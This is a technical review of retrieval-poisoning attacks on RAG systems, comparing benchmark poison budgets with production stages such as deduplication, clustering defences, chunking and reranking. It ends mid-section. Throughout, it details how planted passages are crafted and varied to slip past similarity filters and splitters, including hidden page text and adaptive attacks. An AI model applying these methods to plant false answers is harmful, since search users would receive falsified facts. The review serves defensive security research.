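# Whether small retrieval-poisoning budgets measured on benchmarks hold against production search

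## What a poison budget is and how benchmarks measured it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from texts that a search step has just fetched. A language model alone can draw only on training data that ends at a cut-off date, and its answers sometimes contain made-up facts. RAG eases both problems by keeping the facts in a separate collection of texts (the corpus), which the operator can update at any time. Bing's search, Google's AI Overviews, the answer engine Perplexity and company chatbots that answer from internal documents all use RAG.

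In its simplest form RAG has two steps. A *dense retriever*, which is a model that turns question and passage into separate vectors, gives every passage $d$ in the corpus a score for the question $q$:

$$s(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\,f_T(d)\big)$$

The encoders $f_Q$ and $f_T$ produce the two vectors, and sim measures their similarity, usually by dot product or cosine. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is the *retrieval depth*. The language model then reads the question and those k passages and writes an answer. This setup has no steps between search and answer, so the *final context* (m), the number of passages the model reads after all filtering, equals k. In many production systems, m is much smaller than k.

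The operator of such a system rarely writes the corpus. Anybody can edit Wikipedia or put up a website, and an employee can add a file to the company's document store. A *planted passage* is a text that an attacker has put where the search step can find it, hoping the model will repeat its claim. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, compares this kind of attack, called corpus poisoning, with backdoor attacks, which take effect only when a particular trigger appears, and prompt injection, which inserts instructions rather than false facts. In corpus poisoning, the attacker changes only the corpus, not the user's question, the retriever or the model.

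The *poison budget* (N) is the number of planted passages per *target question*, a question whose answer the attacker wants to change. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of target questions that the system answers with the attacker's chosen answer. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) formally defines the budget as a limit on each question separately, although all the planted passages go into one shared corpus. An experiment with N = 5 and 100 target questions therefore puts 500 planted passages into the corpus, and an attacker who targets a whole subject likewise has to plant N passages for each question.

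### What a planted passage has to do

The standard attack in this literature comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which derives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the passage must be among the k passages that the retriever returns, since otherwise it cannot affect the answer. Under the *generation condition*, the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer once retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* uses a strict working test for generation, in which the model should give the attacker's answer when the planted passage is the only thing in its context.

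The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each passage two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer as fact, and then measured what each part does by itself. With N and k both at five, the retrieval F1-score in their tables equals the share of the five context slots that planted passages filled.

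On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, passages that only repeated the question took every slot and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%. Passages of random characters, which an earlier attack had tuned so that the retriever would select them, took 99% of the slots and reached an ASR of 1%. Passages with the false claim but not the question took 48% of the slots and reached an ASR of 69%. Passages with both the question and the false claim took 96% of the slots and reached an ASR of 97%.

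Results differed on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. The bare false claim took 99% of the slots and reached an ASR of 100%, so the matching part added nothing. On MS MARCO, whose texts come from web pages that Bing had found, the bare claim took only 36% of the slots. The retrieval condition seems harder to meet when more of the corpus covers the same topic, and HotpotQA's corpus apparently had very little else on the topics of its questions.

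*Exposure* occurs when a planted passage reaches the model's final context for a given question. *Conditional success* is how often attacks succeed when exposure has occurred. An ASR combines the two, so a low ASR can result from rare exposure, low conditional success, or both.

Later studies have begun to measure retrieval separately from generation. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) records whether a planted passage appears in the top k, at which rank, and by how much it outscores the best clean passage, and only then counts manipulated answers and refusals. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) leaves out generation, on the grounds that earlier tests varied the content of the passages, the attacker's knowledge of the question and the poison budget at the same time.

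### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou, Geng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of *PoisonedRAG* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, with the same main figures as the 2024 text. They drew 100 closed-ended questions, which have a single short factual answer, from each of the three datasets, in ten batches of ten. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it was wrong. They then planted five short passages per question and used the Contriever retriever to fetch the top five passages from the whole corpus.

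The study tested two kinds of attacker. The white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can tune passages against them. The black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters and cannot query the retriever. Neither can see the corpus or use the target model. The difference in results was small (both reached 97% on NQ with Google's PaLM 2), so the black-box figures, given below, are more interesting.

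| | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts in the corpus | 2,681,468 | 5,233,329 | 8,841,823 |
| Correct answers with no attack | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Context slots that planted passages took | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| ASR with PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Lowest and highest ASR over eight models | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| ASR with 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages as the corpus | 95% | 100% | 94% |

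The eight models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the ASRs in the table show only how models of that generation responded to a context full of false but fluent text.

The black-box ASR changed little with two other dense retrievers, staying between 95% and 100% on NQ and HotpotQA and between 83% and 87% on MS MARCO. The attack also had little effect on other questions. Planted passages appeared in the context for 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted NQ questions and changed no answers in the black-box setting.

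The corpora in the first row of the table already contain millions of texts, and the last row gives results for a larger one. Zou and colleagues split the English Wikipedia as of December 2018 into 100-word passages and planted the same five passages per question. This corpus was two to eight times as large, but the ASR hardly changed. For the MS MARCO questions it rose by three points, and the planted passages' share of the slots rose from 89% to 95%. The most likely reason is that MS MARCO's corpus contains web pages that a search had already returned for these questions, while Wikipedia often has less text that can compete with a planted passage.

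If so, the number of close competitors is a better guide to the budget than the size of the corpus. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and found that the black-box attack success rate on NQ fell from 62% to 11% when they added more texts with the correct answer. Smaller, second-hand evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which cites a reproduction by J. Lin in which attacks succeeded less often as the knowledge base grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. That corpus is tiny next to Wikipedia, and the drop may simply reflect the addition of relevant documents where there had been none.

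The 62% figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack on the ordinary NQ corpus, where Zou and colleagues had 97%. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and got 81% on both HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Retrieval was practically unchanged, with F1-scores of 0.96 on NQ, 1.00 on HotpotQA and 0.93 on MS MARCO, but the poisoned texts produced the attacker's answer less often once retrieved. An F1-score of 1.00 is possible only if N equals k, so the set-up matched in that respect. The newer model may explain the lower success rate. The scoring may also explain some of it, since Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, while Zou and colleagues looked for a matching string.

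String matching counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. In one case GPT-4 replied that John Williams had written the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in our reality it was Andrew Lloyd Webber. The attack counted as a success because the reply contained "John Williams". Zou and colleagues checked the NQ results by hand and found an attack success rate of 92% for GPT-4, compared with 97% by string matching. For PaLM 2, the rate found by hand was one percentage point higher than by string matching.

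*Divide and Doubt* counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's answer appears and the correct one does not. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, go further and check whether the model endorses the target answer or only mentions it. In their tests on HotpotQA and NQ, the choice of criterion changed which defence ranked best. Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the attack.

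Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on two more elaborate kinds of RAG. Self-RAG trains the language model to decide when to use retrieved passages and to criticise its own drafts. Corrective RAG adds a small evaluator that grades the passages for relevance. The black-box ASR fell to 73–87% with Self-RAG and 74–78% with Corrective RAG, while the retrieval scores did not change. These rates are still high, and there is no obvious reason a relevance evaluator would reject a passage that is highly relevant but false. But the drop of around 20 points on NQ is an early sign that the steps after retrieval affect the attack's success.

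### Why N counts only against k

Nearly every number above comes from the default setting of five planted passages (N = 5) and five retrieved passages (k = 5). Zou and colleagues took k = 5 from earlier work on RAG and set N to match. When all five planted passages meet the retrieval condition, they fill the whole context and the model sees no clean text. Checking whether the model then repeats the false answer is a fairly weak test, since nothing in the context points to the right one.

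They also measured what happens when some clean text gets through, by fixing how many of the five passages in the context were planted. These are the ASRs for the black-box attack:

| Planted passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The table's numbers agree with the headline results. On NQ, planted passages took an average of 4.8 of the five slots. If four in five questions had five planted passages and the rest had four planted and one clean, the table predicts an ASR of 98%, compared with the measured 97%.

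In the table, one planted passage among four clean ones succeeded on about half of the questions, so planted passages don't need to be in the majority. Going from one planted passage to five roughly doubles the ASR. An attacker content with half the questions therefore needs one passage in the context, while an attacker who wants nearly all of them needs to replace all the clean ones. A poison budget means little without a k and a target ASR, but it is often quoted without them. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, summarises the PoisonedRAG result as five poisons per query for an ASR above 90%, without giving k in that sentence.

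The ablations of N and k show the same dependence. With k at five, the ASR rose as N went up to five and then levelled off, because there is no slot for a sixth planted passage. With N at five, the ASR was high for every k up to five and fell as k grew beyond that. Nearly all the planted passages were still retrieved at larger k, but with more clean passages alongside them.

Zou and colleagues then tested a possible defence they call knowledge expansion, raising k to 50 so that planted passages made up about a tenth of what the model read. On HotpotQA the black-box ASR was still 41%, and the white-box ASR 43%. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so its margin of error is about ten points either way, but even 31% would be high for five passages out of fifty. The ASR rose again when the researchers raised N with k still at 50. A larger k therefore means the attacker has to plant more passages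 to reach the same ASR, but the operator's model also has to process ten times as much text for every question.

HotpotQA is the favourable case for the attacker because, as noted earlier, its corpus offers little competition, and many of the 45 other passages were probably irrelevant. Clean passages dilute an attack if they contain the correct answer, while irrelevant ones mostly make the context longer.

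A larger k can even help the attacker. The PoisonedRAG passages echo the wording of the question, so they rank at or near the top and are retrieved even when k is small. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) criticises this dependence on the exact question as impractical. In its own experiments, the share of questions that retrieved a planted passage rose as k went from 5 to 20. Each planted passage also made up a smaller share of the context, and the net effect depended on the model. The rate of targeted answers stayed fairly stable for GPT-4o-mini but varied much more for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Unlike the attacker in the PoisonedRAG tables, one who doesn't know how users will phrase the question may want a system that retrieves more passages.

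Other researchers have lowered the budget from five documents per question to one. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) attack with a single document per question and report considerably higher success rates than earlier attacks across six language models. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also uses one text per question. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues for one document on practical grounds, because an adversary may be able to edit one public paragraph or create one indexed page but cannot reliably control several documents that support each other. By that standard, N = 5 assumes a stronger attacker than most.

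So an attacker needs fewer passages than the published number if the passages are better designed, and more if the context contains more and better competing text. Both effects occur in the simple two-step system, without any of the components an operator would normally add.

### The stages a production system adds

Deduplication removes texts that are identical, or almost identical by some stated measure. An exact-match filter changed none of the ASRs when Zou and colleagues tried it, even though the five passages all push one answer. Chunking cuts longer documents into pieces (*chunks*) that the system indexes and retrieves separately, so the attacker no longer fully controls where a passage begins and ends. A *cross-encoder reranker*, a model that reads question and passage together, reorders the k retrieved passages, and the system keeps only the best m. Source weighting adds a score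 for the site or author of a text, its *source authority*. This score is separate from the text's relevance, and a new page on an unknown domain has had no time to build it up. Live search replaces the fixed corpus with whatever a search engine returns from the web at that moment, often for a query that the system has reworded.

These do not necessarily all make the attack harder. A system that retrieves 50 passages and keeps five reduces the context to the size at which five planted passages were enough, if those passages survive the cut. Early evidence on whether they do is mixed. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks "degrade severely after chunking and reranking", but that a new attack designed for both stages does substantially better. The new attack is an *adaptive attack*, meaning that its designer knows the filter it will face, which makes it harder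 to credit a stage with a fixed amount of protection.

Which of these stages raise the number of planted passages an attacker needs, by how much, and does the increase last once the attacker knows the stage is there?

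## Deduplication and near-identical passages

The five passages in a PoisonedRAG attack all give the same false answer to the same question. A system that treated them as duplicates could keep one and fill the other four places in the context with clean text, so injecting five passages would be no more effective than injecting one. This depends on how the system defines a duplicate. A filter can compare texts by characters, wording or meaning, and five passages that have little in common under one comparison can be nearly identical under another.

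### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never share one. Finding exact duplicates therefore takes very little compute. A crawler can hash every page as it arrives, and the indexer can hash every chunk before storing it.

Zou and colleagues hashed all the texts in their poisoned corpora with SHA-256 and filtered out exact duplicates, but this left every attack success rate unchanged. Changing a single word produces a completely different hash, and GPT-4 had written the false claim afresh for each passage. No two of the five passages for each question had the same wording, so the filter had nothing to remove.

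This is a very weak test of deduplication. If someone copies one page onto five websites, exact hashing removes four of the copies. But a language model can reword a 40-word passage in moments to avoid this, and the attackers in this literature already use language models.

### Shared wording

Search engines have long had to deal with pages that are almost the same, such as mirror sites or syndicated news stories under different headlines. The usual method cuts each text into overlapping runs of words, called *shingles*. With three-word shingles, a text of $n$ words has $n-2$ of them. If $A$ and $B$ are the shingle sets of two texts, their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shingles in both sets divided by the number in either:

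$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Systems that use this measure usually treat two texts as near-duplicates when $J$ exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9.

Suppose two planted passages of 40 words each share a 10-word question and no other run of three words. Each passage has 38 shingles, 8 of which come from the question, so the union contains 38 + 38 − 8 = 68 shingles and $J$ = 8/68 = 0.12. To reach 0.8, the passages would need 34 shingles in common, equivalent to an identical run of 36 words. Small edits also lower $J$ sharply in short texts. If two copies of a 40-word passage differ by two words in different places, $J$ is 32/44 = 0.73.

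Comparing every pair of texts in a corpus of millions would take far too long, so large systems store compact fingerprints instead. *MinHash* applies a hash function to all the shingles of a text and keeps only the smallest value. Every shingle in the union of two texts is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the texts agree only if that shingle belongs to both. The probability of agreement therefore equals $J$. A system might repeat this with 100 hash functions, split the 100 values into 20 groups of five, and compare two texts in full only if all five values match in at least one group. The probability of a full comparison is then

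$$1-(1-J^5)^{20}$$

The probability that the system compares two texts is 99.96% when $J$ = 0.8, but only about 0.05% for the two planted passages above.

*SimHash* gives each text a fingerprint, typically of 64 bits. It hashes each feature of the text (a word or a shingle) to the same length, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value most features have at that position. Similar texts get fingerprints that differ in few bits, and a common rule treats web pages as near-duplicates if they differ in at most three. With shingles as features, the two planted passages should differ in about 28 bits, while two unrelated texts differ in about 32.

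Operators normally run both methods during crawling or indexing, when they need to check each new text only against stored fingerprints. Many fingerprint the whole page rather than the passage. A page-level filter misses identical passages inside five otherwise different pages, but it may catch five hastily made pages that share a menu and template, even if the planted passages differ. Zou and colleagues did not try this kind of filter. Going by the arithmetic, it would have left their five passages in place.

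### Similar meaning

A filter that compares vectors instead of words can detect planted passages even when their wording differs. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between passages on MS MARCO, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The mean was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among benign ones. Planted passages for one question state the same false fact about the same subject, and dense encoders are built to give such texts similar vectors whatever the wording. Each passage must also lie close to the question's vector to be retrieved, which makes the passages' vectors even more similar.

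The gap is sometimes narrower. With the Contriever encoder, *Divide and Doubt* found a mean similarity of 0.90 on HotpotQA and 0.85 on NQ for black-box PoisonedRAG passages, but only 0.70 and 0.66 for the white-box version. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.82 among benign documents retrieved together, far above the 0.309 of Kim and colleagues. Similarity scales differ across encoders and datasets, so an operator cannot reuse one index's threshold on another.

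A dense index already stores a vector for every chunk, so an operator could remove texts of similar meaning at indexing. Most defences that researchers have tested instead work after retrieval, on the few passages that the search returns. Ten passages form only 45 pairs, so comparing them adds little delay. Zheng and colleagues' filter takes about 0.05 seconds per question.

### Filters that remove the whole group

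Ordinary deduplication keeps one copy of a repeated passage. Some post-retrieval defences discard every passage in a group of suspiciously similar ones, on the theory that the similarity indicates a coordinated attack.

RAGDefender, developed by Kim and colleagues, first estimates how many retrieved passages are planted. For questions with a single-fact answer, it splits the passages into two clusters by their vectors. It then picks the five most characteristic words in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If most passages do, it treats the larger cluster as planted, and otherwise the smaller one. For questions that need several sources, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest of the set. It then ranks all pairs of passages by similarity and removes the estimated number of passages, starting with those that appear most often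 in the closest pairs.

On NQ, with 20 planted passages beside five clean ones, RAGDefender cut the ASR against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. With GPT-4o, the ASR was 3% for each of three attacks. Kim and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on MS MARCO. Attackers who made the planted passages less similar to one another reached 15%, and those who used synonyms, paraphrase or a mixture of methods reached 8–13%. Planting many more passages was more effective. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-7B, the ASR rose from 8% when planted and clean passages were equal in number to 82% when planted passages outnumbered clean ones by a hundred to one. That test used two clean passages per question, so the higher ratio means about 200 planted passages, which an operator should be able to spot by other means.

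These results are hard to reconcile with those of *Divide and Doubt*, which ran RAGDefender against the same ordinary black-box attack and found ASRs of 87–96% on HotpotQA and 75–86% on NQ. The difference probably comes from the mix of passages retrieved. Kim and colleagues assume that at least one benign passage is retrieved, and their test sets for NQ and MS MARCO contained the passage with the correct answer. *Divide and Doubt* kept the original setting of N = 5 and k = 5, in which planted passages fill nearly every slot. RAGDefender can remove some of them, but the remaining text is still planted, and removing passages cannot supply the right answer.

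Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, avoid this problem by retrieving ten passages where the undefended system would retrieve five. GuardRAG then works in three steps:

1. Where two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
2. It groups the remaining passages into clusters, with a distance limit that it sets separately for each question from the distances between neighbouring passages.
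3. It scores every cluster of at least three passages by relevance to the question, size and tightness, and removes the cluster with the highest score.

Jiao and colleagues checked the assumption behind this design on 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets. In 896 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the benign ones, and in 862, all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single cluster. With the defence and five planted passages per question, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack had an average success rate of 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on NQ and 8.0% on MS MARCO, across six models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5. Without a defence, and with the same ten passages, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 23–40% of questions and Llama-2-13B for 77–87%.

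Retrieving extra passages seems to matter most for answer accuracy. Jiao and colleagues tested the clustering steps on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and three planted passages. With only five passages retrieved, the filter cut the attack success rate from 76% to 8%, but the model answered just 60% of the questions correctly. With ten passages and the full procedure, the attack success rate was 3% and accuracy rose to 86%.

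GuardRAG did worse against an attacker who knows how it works. Splitting the five planted passages into groups of three and two barely helped the attacker, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 6%. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were less alike. The ASR was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence, and 28% of the retrieved planted passages stayed in the context after filtering. This attack requires repeated access to the filter's decisions, which an outsider would rarely have.

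### When honest sources agree

Honest sources often repeat each other. A dozen news stories may copy the same press release, and many websites paraphrase the same encyclopedia article. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on such text with no attack present. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%, since the 0.98 rule removed all but one copy. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72%. The paraphrases were different enough to pass the 0.98 rule but similar enough to form a tight cluster, and GuardRAG removed an average of 3.56 passages per question as suspicious.

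An 18-point loss with nobody attacking is a lot for a production system to accept. It also probably falls on the wrong questions, those about well-documented facts, because many independent pages state such facts in similar terms and can be removed by mistake. An obscure topic with one good source has no such cluster of honest pages.

GRADA, the filter of Zheng and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption and favours passages that resemble each other. It retrieves ten passages and links every pair, with a link strength of

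$$w_{ij}=\max\big(\mathrm{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q)+\mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\ 0\big)$$

where $q$ is the question and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The first term rewards two passages for being similar to each other, and the second penalises them for being close to the question. GRADA then passes scores along the links over and over, much as Google's original PageRank did with links between web pages, and keeps the five passages with the highest scores. A planted passage that echoes the question but has little in common with the honest passages ends up with weak links and a low score.

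Zheng and colleagues planted only one passage per question. They reasoned that a clustering step would merge repeated passages anyway, and that five planted passages in a five-passage context made every attack succeed. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, GRADA cut the attack success rate from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA, from 56% to 3% on NQ and from 47% to 9% on MS MARCO. On clean text, accuracy fell from 64% to 50% on HotpotQA but hardly changed on MS MARCO and rose slightly on NQ. The articles behind a HotpotQA question often cover different subjects, so they are unlikely to resemble each other.

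| | RAGDefender | GuardRAG | GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of close agreement between passages | Removal | Removal, for groups of three or more | Higher rank |
| Planted passages per question | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Passages that the filter processed | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| ASR on NQ without and with the filter | 89% → 2% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 40% → 0% (GPT-4o) | 56% → 3% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) |
| Largest reported loss of accuracy on clean text | 2 points (NQ) | 18 points (paraphrased sources) | 14 points (HotpotQA) |

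Each filter does well against the number of planted passages its design assumes. GRADA needs the planted passages to be a minority, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it gets worse as more are planted, presumably because the planted passages raise each other's scores. GuardRAG removes nothing unless a cluster contains at least three passages. Choosing one of these filters therefore means, in effect, guessing how many passages an attacker will plant.

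### Planted passages that differ from each other

An attacker facing a similarity filter can make the passages less similar while keeping the same false answer. The attack in *Divide and Doubt* does this with five passages per question. Four support the false answer in different styles and with different context, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming it. The passages' mean similarity under Contriever was 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.63 on NQ, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for the ordinary attack.

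Varying the passages did not help the attacker when there was no defence. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90–92% for varied passages and 89–91% for ordinary ones. Varied passages did better against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, two defences that cluster the retrieved passages and then have a language model check those that remain. On HotpotQA, the ordinary black-box attack averaged 2.3% ASR against each defence, while the varied passages averaged 29% and 26%. On NQ, the ordinary attack reached about 4% and the varied passages 18–19%. Each individual result is based on 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but the varied passages did better in every comparison against these two defences.

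A further experiment with the Qwen2.5-7B model tested the attack with and without its usual limit on how much wording the five planted passages share. With the limit, 90.5% of the retrieved planted passages survived the clustering filter, and the average ASR against the two defences was 43.6%. Without it, 42.9% survived and the ASR was 26.5%. Even with the limit, the ASR was less than half of the 93% reached without a defence. Since the clustering removed few passages in that case, most of the remaining protection must come from the language-model check, which draws partly on what the model already knows. That check should help less with recent events or a company's internal documents.

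*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) spreads the false claim more thinly. It also uses five documents per question, but about 80% of each is harmless text on the topic, and only one makes the claim fairly directly. The study ran 108 configurations, varying the dataset, retriever, retrieval depth, number of databases and model. None included a duplicate or cluster filter, so the study shows how the attack behaves in retrieval but not whether it would get past GuardRAG or TrustRAG.

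The results are regression coefficients, which give the average change in the ASR when one setting changes and the others stay the same. Raising k from 2 to 5 added about 8 points, more evidence that retrieving more passages can help an attacker who relies on several weak ones. Adding a second, clean database lowered the ASR by about 8 points, and poisoning both databases added 11. The two databases held copies of the same dataset, and the planted documents were probably copies too. If so, a system that hashed texts across its databases would remove the second set, and much of the 11-point gain should disappear.

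Pereira and colleagues also introduce a score for how visible the poisoning is in a document, and most of their text counts as normal under it. Stating the false answer outright adds the most points to the score, and their attack is designed to avoid doing that in most of its documents, so this result is weak evidence that an independent detector would miss them.

If an attacker spreads a claim thinly across passages, several of them must reach the context together, whereas an ordinary planted passage can work alone. Any later stage that keeps only a few passages, such as a reranker, should therefore hurt this attack more than an attack that puts the complete claim in each passage.

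### A budget of one

The other way past these filters is to plant a single passage, which leaves a hash or shingle filter no duplicate to remove. GuardRAG does not filter clusters of fewer than three passages, so a single planted passage stays in the context unless it is grouped with legitimate ones. GuardRAG's first step can even help the attacker. If all five planted passages had a similarity above 0.98, that step would reduce them to one, and the clustering would then leave the remaining one in place.

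Without a defense, a lone poisoned passage succeeded in 47–59% of Zheng and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41–51% with Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. Zou and colleagues got similar results with one planted passage among four clean ones. These passages came from an attack designed for a budget of five, whereas single-document attacks such as DenialRAG and CorruptRAG (the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) build one passage to work without support from others. A figure of around 50% is therefore better read as the success rate of an ordinary poisoned passage by itself than as a ceiling for a single document.

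Attacks may succeed less often against newer models. In Jiao and colleagues' tests without defenses, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to only 23–40% of questions, even though five of its ten passages were planted. One planted passage of the same kind should succeed less often than five.

Filters can also work against a single planted passage, though less easily. GRADA cut the attack success rate to 3–10% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the planted passages contained the question itself and had little in common with legitimate documents. An adaptive attacker would presumably make the passage look more like the legitimate ones, which none of the four attacks in Zheng and colleagues' main experiments does. Against RAGDefender, one planted passage still succeeded on 20% of HotpotQA questions with Vicuna-7B.

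*Divide and Doubt* also suggests that repetition can backfire. It tested budgets of one to five planted passages per question on HotpotQA and averaged the results over three models and nine system configurations, eight of which included a defence. The ordinary black-box attack did worse with two passages than with one, then improved with each further passage. Two similar passages probably give the clustering defences something to match but are too few to dominate the context.

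### What five passages are worth if they count as one

How much deduplication weakens the attack depends heavily on where the merging happens. If the system merges the five passages at indexing, the corpus contains one planted passage, and the retriever fills the other four places with clean text. The single-passage figures then apply, and the ordinary attack's ASR drops from over 90% to about half. If the filter merges only two pairs, three planted passages remain, and Zou and colleagues still measured a high ASR with three out of five.

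Merging after retrieval gives a different result if the system does not fetch replacements. Suppose k is five, all five retrieved passages are planted, and the filter keeps one. The model then reads only a passage with the false answer, which is how PoisonedRAG tests its generation condition, so the attack success rate should hardly fall. Deduplication at this point protects the answer only if the system retrieves more passages than it needs, as GuardRAG and GRADA do.

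To raise the ASR back above 50%, an attacker needs more passages that count as separate. On NQ, the second planted passage in the context added more to the ASR than any later one did. *Divide and Doubt* demonstrates that writing a second distinct text takes almost no effort, and exact or shingle-based filters won't flag it as a duplicate. Publishing the texts on separate sites is more work, but five different texts on one new website are easy to group by address even when their vectors are far apart.

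## Chunking, cross-encoder reranking and the cut to the final context

Five planted passages that differ enough to pass a duplicate filter can still lose their effect if the splitter cuts them when dividing documents into chunks, or if the reranker places them below the chunks the system keeps. The duplicate filter compares texts with one another, while the splitter and reranker handle each text separately.

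### Where the splitter cuts

A dense encoder turns a text of any length into a single vector. The vector of a twenty-page report holds little about any one fact, so a search for a specific fact would rarely retrieve the report. Splitting documents into short chunks solves this. The simplest splitters start a new chunk after a fixed number of tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process), while others split only at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Operators usually choose the chunk size by trying several on test questions. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested sizes this way and got the best answers from chunks of 128 tokens, about 100 English words, with three chunks in the final context.

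A planted text that forms a whole page and is shorter than a chunk stays in one piece. The attacker has a problem when the text sits inside a longer page, such as a Wikipedia article or a discussion thread, because the cuts fall at points the attacker can't see. Suppose the splitter makes chunks of $c$ tokens and repeats the last $o$ tokens of each chunk at the start of the next. If a planted text of $\ell$ tokens, with $\ell \le c$, is equally likely to begin anywhere relative to the cuts, the probability that no chunk contains all of it is

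$$P=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell-1-o}{c-o}\right)$$

A text of 40 tokens, or about 32 words, has a 30% chance of being split across 128-token chunks with no overlap. An overlap of 20 tokens lowers the chance to 18%, and an overlap of 39 tokens or more brings it to zero. Many operators overlap chunks to keep legitimate text intact, and this protects planted text equally well.

Each PoisonedRAG passage begins with the question and continues with the false claim. If a sentence-level splitter separates the two, the index holds five chunks with only the question and five with only the claim. The question chunks would probably push the claim chunks out of the results, since the bare question took every slot in the tests by Zou and colleagues and almost never produced the attacker's answer. But the five question chunks are identical, so an exact-duplicate filter that runs on chunks would delete four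 of them and make room for the claims. The filter did nothing against the original attack, but here it would help the attacker. This is a prediction from separate experiments, and a splitter that cuts in the middle of the claim would weaken the attack more.

Hu and colleagues designed the Confundo attack to survive document splitting. They trained a small language model to write short texts that still work when the splitter cuts them or the user rewords the question. For each question, they put one such text, averaging 31 words, into a longer document. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the attack success rate was 88% with both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. A version without the robustness training reached 62% and 59%. The retriever still found that version's texts for 91% of the questions, against 100% for the full version, so most of the loss came after retrieval. Presumably the chunk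 the model read often contained only part of the claim.

Chang and colleagues' single-document attack came second in the same comparison. It worked on 54% of the questions against Llama-3-8B, even though the splitter must have cut most of its texts, which average 115 words and are too long for a 128-token chunk. PoisonedRAG did worse, but the comparison is probably unfair to it. The sample PoisonedRAG text that Hu and colleagues print includes the false claim but leaves out the question, which is the part that gets the passage retrieved.

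Larger chunks help some attacks and hurt others. Larger chunks split fewer planted texts, but a short planted text makes up less of a large chunk and has less influence on the chunk's vector. Confundo's attack success rate fell slightly as the chunks grew, while some older attacks did better.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues hid text in the code of a long homepage for an invented academic. A RAG system that had correctly answered 40 questions about this person could then answer only two of them. The corpus presumably held no other source on the academic, which makes the attacker's task about as easy as it can be. An extraction step that keeps only the text visible to human visitors would also have removed the hidden text before the splitter processed the page.

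### Scoring the question and the passage together

A dense retriever computes a vector for each chunk during indexing, before anyone asks a question. At question time it only compares vectors, which is fast even with millions of chunks. But a single vector can't keep every detail that a future question may depend on. For example, a page about the opening of a bridge and a page about its closure may have almost the same vector.

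A cross-encoder takes the question and one chunk as a single input and returns a score,

$$s_{\mathrm{ce}}(q,d)=g(q\,\|\,d)$$

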